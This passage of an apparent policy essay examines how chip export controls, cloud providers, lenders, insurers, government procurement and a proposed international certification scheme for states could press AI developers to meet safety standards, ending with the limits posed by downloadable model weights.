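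The United States uses this leverage mainly against China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such centres had let Chinese developers use chips they could not import. The Business Times reported that one of these developers, Moonshot, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

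Moonshot's forecast suggests that chip suppliers can seriously harm a developer. But Moonshot could not regain access to chips by meeting a safety standard, because the rule depends on who uses the chips, not on how carefully they train models. Export licences can carry other conditions. In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia if they met strict security and reporting requirements, which were meant to keep chips away from unauthorised users. Still, the United Arab Emirates once promised to follow IAEA standards before importing reactors, and it might accept AI safety standards on similar terms.

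Cloud providers could refuse to rent chips to a developer that had not tested its models. They have little reason to do so on their own, since the largest ones, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also invest in AI developers and build models themselves. A provider that turned away a careless developer would lose income, possibly to a competitor. Governments could solve that problem by imposing the same condition on every provider, but the pressure would then come from the law rather than the market.

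Lenders to nuclear projects have reason to insist on caution, because they receive the same interest however well a reactor performs and can lose the whole loan if the project fails. Shareholders in an AI company, however, profit if it grows faster than its rivals, so they may see extra testing as a costly delay. Lenders that finance data centres are more like nuclear lenders, but their repayment usually depends on the building and its customers, not on whether a particular model is safe.

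Investors could use the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which offers companies a voluntary approach to addressing the harmful effects of AI. Here "due diligence" means the checks a company makes, not the care one state owes another. A bank could write the guidance into a loan contract, as export credit agencies do with IAEA standards. But the bank would mainly be checking how the company handles risk, because the guidance does not set technical limits for frontier models.

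Insurers seem better placed to demand safety, since they pay when something goes wrong, but many have chosen to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude injuries and losses caused by generative AI from general business policies. Other insurers sell special cover, and Tran notes that major insurers are testing policies for losses from chatbots' false answers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, insures AI agents after an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.

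Widespread use of the same model partly explains insurers' caution. If 10,000 customers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a claim each year, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and price accordingly. If all 10,000 use one model, they may go for decades without a claim and then all claim at once. The average number of claims is the same, but the insurer could go bankrupt in the bad year.

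An exclusion also ends the insurer's influence, because a company without cover has no policy conditions to meet. AI developers can usually operate without insurance, whereas liability treaties require nuclear operators to have it. Governments could make cover compulsory for AI developers and help pay for the largest losses, as they do for nuclear accidents, and require a safety standard in return. Tran questions whether taxpayers should support private AI companies in this way, because the public benefit is less clear than with vaccines or clean energy.

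Governments are also large customers. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a report by the UN's human rights office applies states' human rights duties to the AI they buy as well as the AI they develop. But governments can also use their purchasing power to impose domestic political requirements instead of international safety standards. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

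Some private customers ask suppliers to meet an international standard. Microsoft, for example, requires certification to ISO/IEC 42001 from some suppliers whose AI systems have sensitive uses. Before issuing the certificate, an auditor checks that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its work, but the certificate does not establish that a particular model is safe to release. Demand for it still shows that a customer will use an international standard when a suitable one exists and auditors can check compliance.

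### A proposal to certify states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed using trade to put pressure on states. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would supervise the companies, so foreign inspectors would have less opportunity to learn the companies' secrets. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.

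To qualify, a country might have to require licences for training and releasing powerful models, running the companies that train them, and operating large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example, that licensing could begin with models trained using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. California's 2025 law uses a threshold a hundred times higher, so a certifying body would have to revise such numbers often.

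Certified states would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and would stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. Belfield later proposed a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, also suggested making market access depend on compliance with global standards.

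Shipping and aviation already work partly in this way. An international body audits each country's oversight, and other countries can then delay that country's ships or restrict its airlines. Trager and colleagues note that countries making such decisions may also look to those of other governments, such as Britain's decision in 2015 to stop flights to Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai desert.

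Enforcement is usually the weakest part of an international agreement, because each government would rather leave others to punish violators. Trager and colleagues suggested making restrictions on trade with uncertified countries a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading freely with them could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and members would have to act together to stop it.

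The same design makes the agreement vulnerable if an important member leaves. Suppose a country will stay certified as long as members buy at least 30 per cent of its AI-related exports, and they now buy 60 per cent. If a member that buys 35 per cent leaves, the remaining members buy only 25 per cent, so the country leaves too. Its departure makes membership less valuable to other countries. Trager and colleagues warned that the loss of a few key markets might be enough to start this chain of departures.

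Certification would still be voluntary in law, but a state that already imports chips would lose access to them if it refused, so for that state the scheme would be a threat. A country with hardly any advanced chips might see it as an offer, particularly if certification brought access to chips, models and assistance. Poorer states would therefore be freer to refuse than states that had already built an AI industry.

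### States that make chips

Trade restrictions would have the least effect on the countries whose participation matters most. American companies rely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, but they design most of the leading AI chips, so other countries could not easily deny the United States access to them. An export agreement without the United States would also lack the country with the most control over where advanced chips go.

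China is more exposed, as Moonshot's dependence on foreign data centres shows. But Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips, and each new restriction gives the government another reason to support them. Chinese chips can weaken the threat without matching the best American ones, as long as they are good enough for the Chinese government to prefer slower progress to foreign certification.

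China can also retaliate. In late 2025, after China announced tight controls on rare-earth mineral exports, the United States suspended one of its own export rules for a year as part of a truce between the two countries. A certifying organisation that excluded China might face similar retaliation. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that the leading powers' interests differ more over AI than they did over nuclear energy, where nuclear-armed states all wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons.

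Import restrictions could work without the United States if a large market such as the EU imposed them, but they would be very difficult to apply as written. European customs officers can identify a shipment of chips, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an American model to design an imported car. Engineers, accountants and programmers throughout the world now use AI, so a ban on every product made with uncertified AI would cover much of world trade. A narrower rule for AI models and services would be more practical. It would also put most of the pressure on developers, who would have to persuade their government to seek certification.

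### Downloadable models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. The best of these models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest models whose weights are unpublished. They already have prominent users outside China. In October 2025, for example, Airbnb's chief executive said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

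A state that relies on downloaded models has much less to fear from losing a supplier than a state that buys a reactor. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but a hospital or ministry can run a capable copy on a few servers and keep using it even if the developer, a cloud company or a foreign government cuts off other services. A reactor buyer needs fuel, parts and often more money for years after signing the contract.

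Suppliers still have some leverage. A government needs many chips to provide a model to millions of people, and it will want newer versions as its copy becomes outdated. Businesses that use the model must still satisfy their customers and insurers. In the EU, the new liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for defects. That company has reason to test a downloaded model even if nobody can make the original developer test it.

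None of these pressures can recall copies of a dangerous model. Withholding chips from a country after its citizens have downloaded one would slow their use of it but leave the copies in place. Any test of whether a model is safe to publish has to happen before the weights are released, and only the state that hosts the developer can readily enforce one. For the most capable downloadable models, that state is usually China, which makes some of its own chips and could refuse certification and lose less than almost any other country would.
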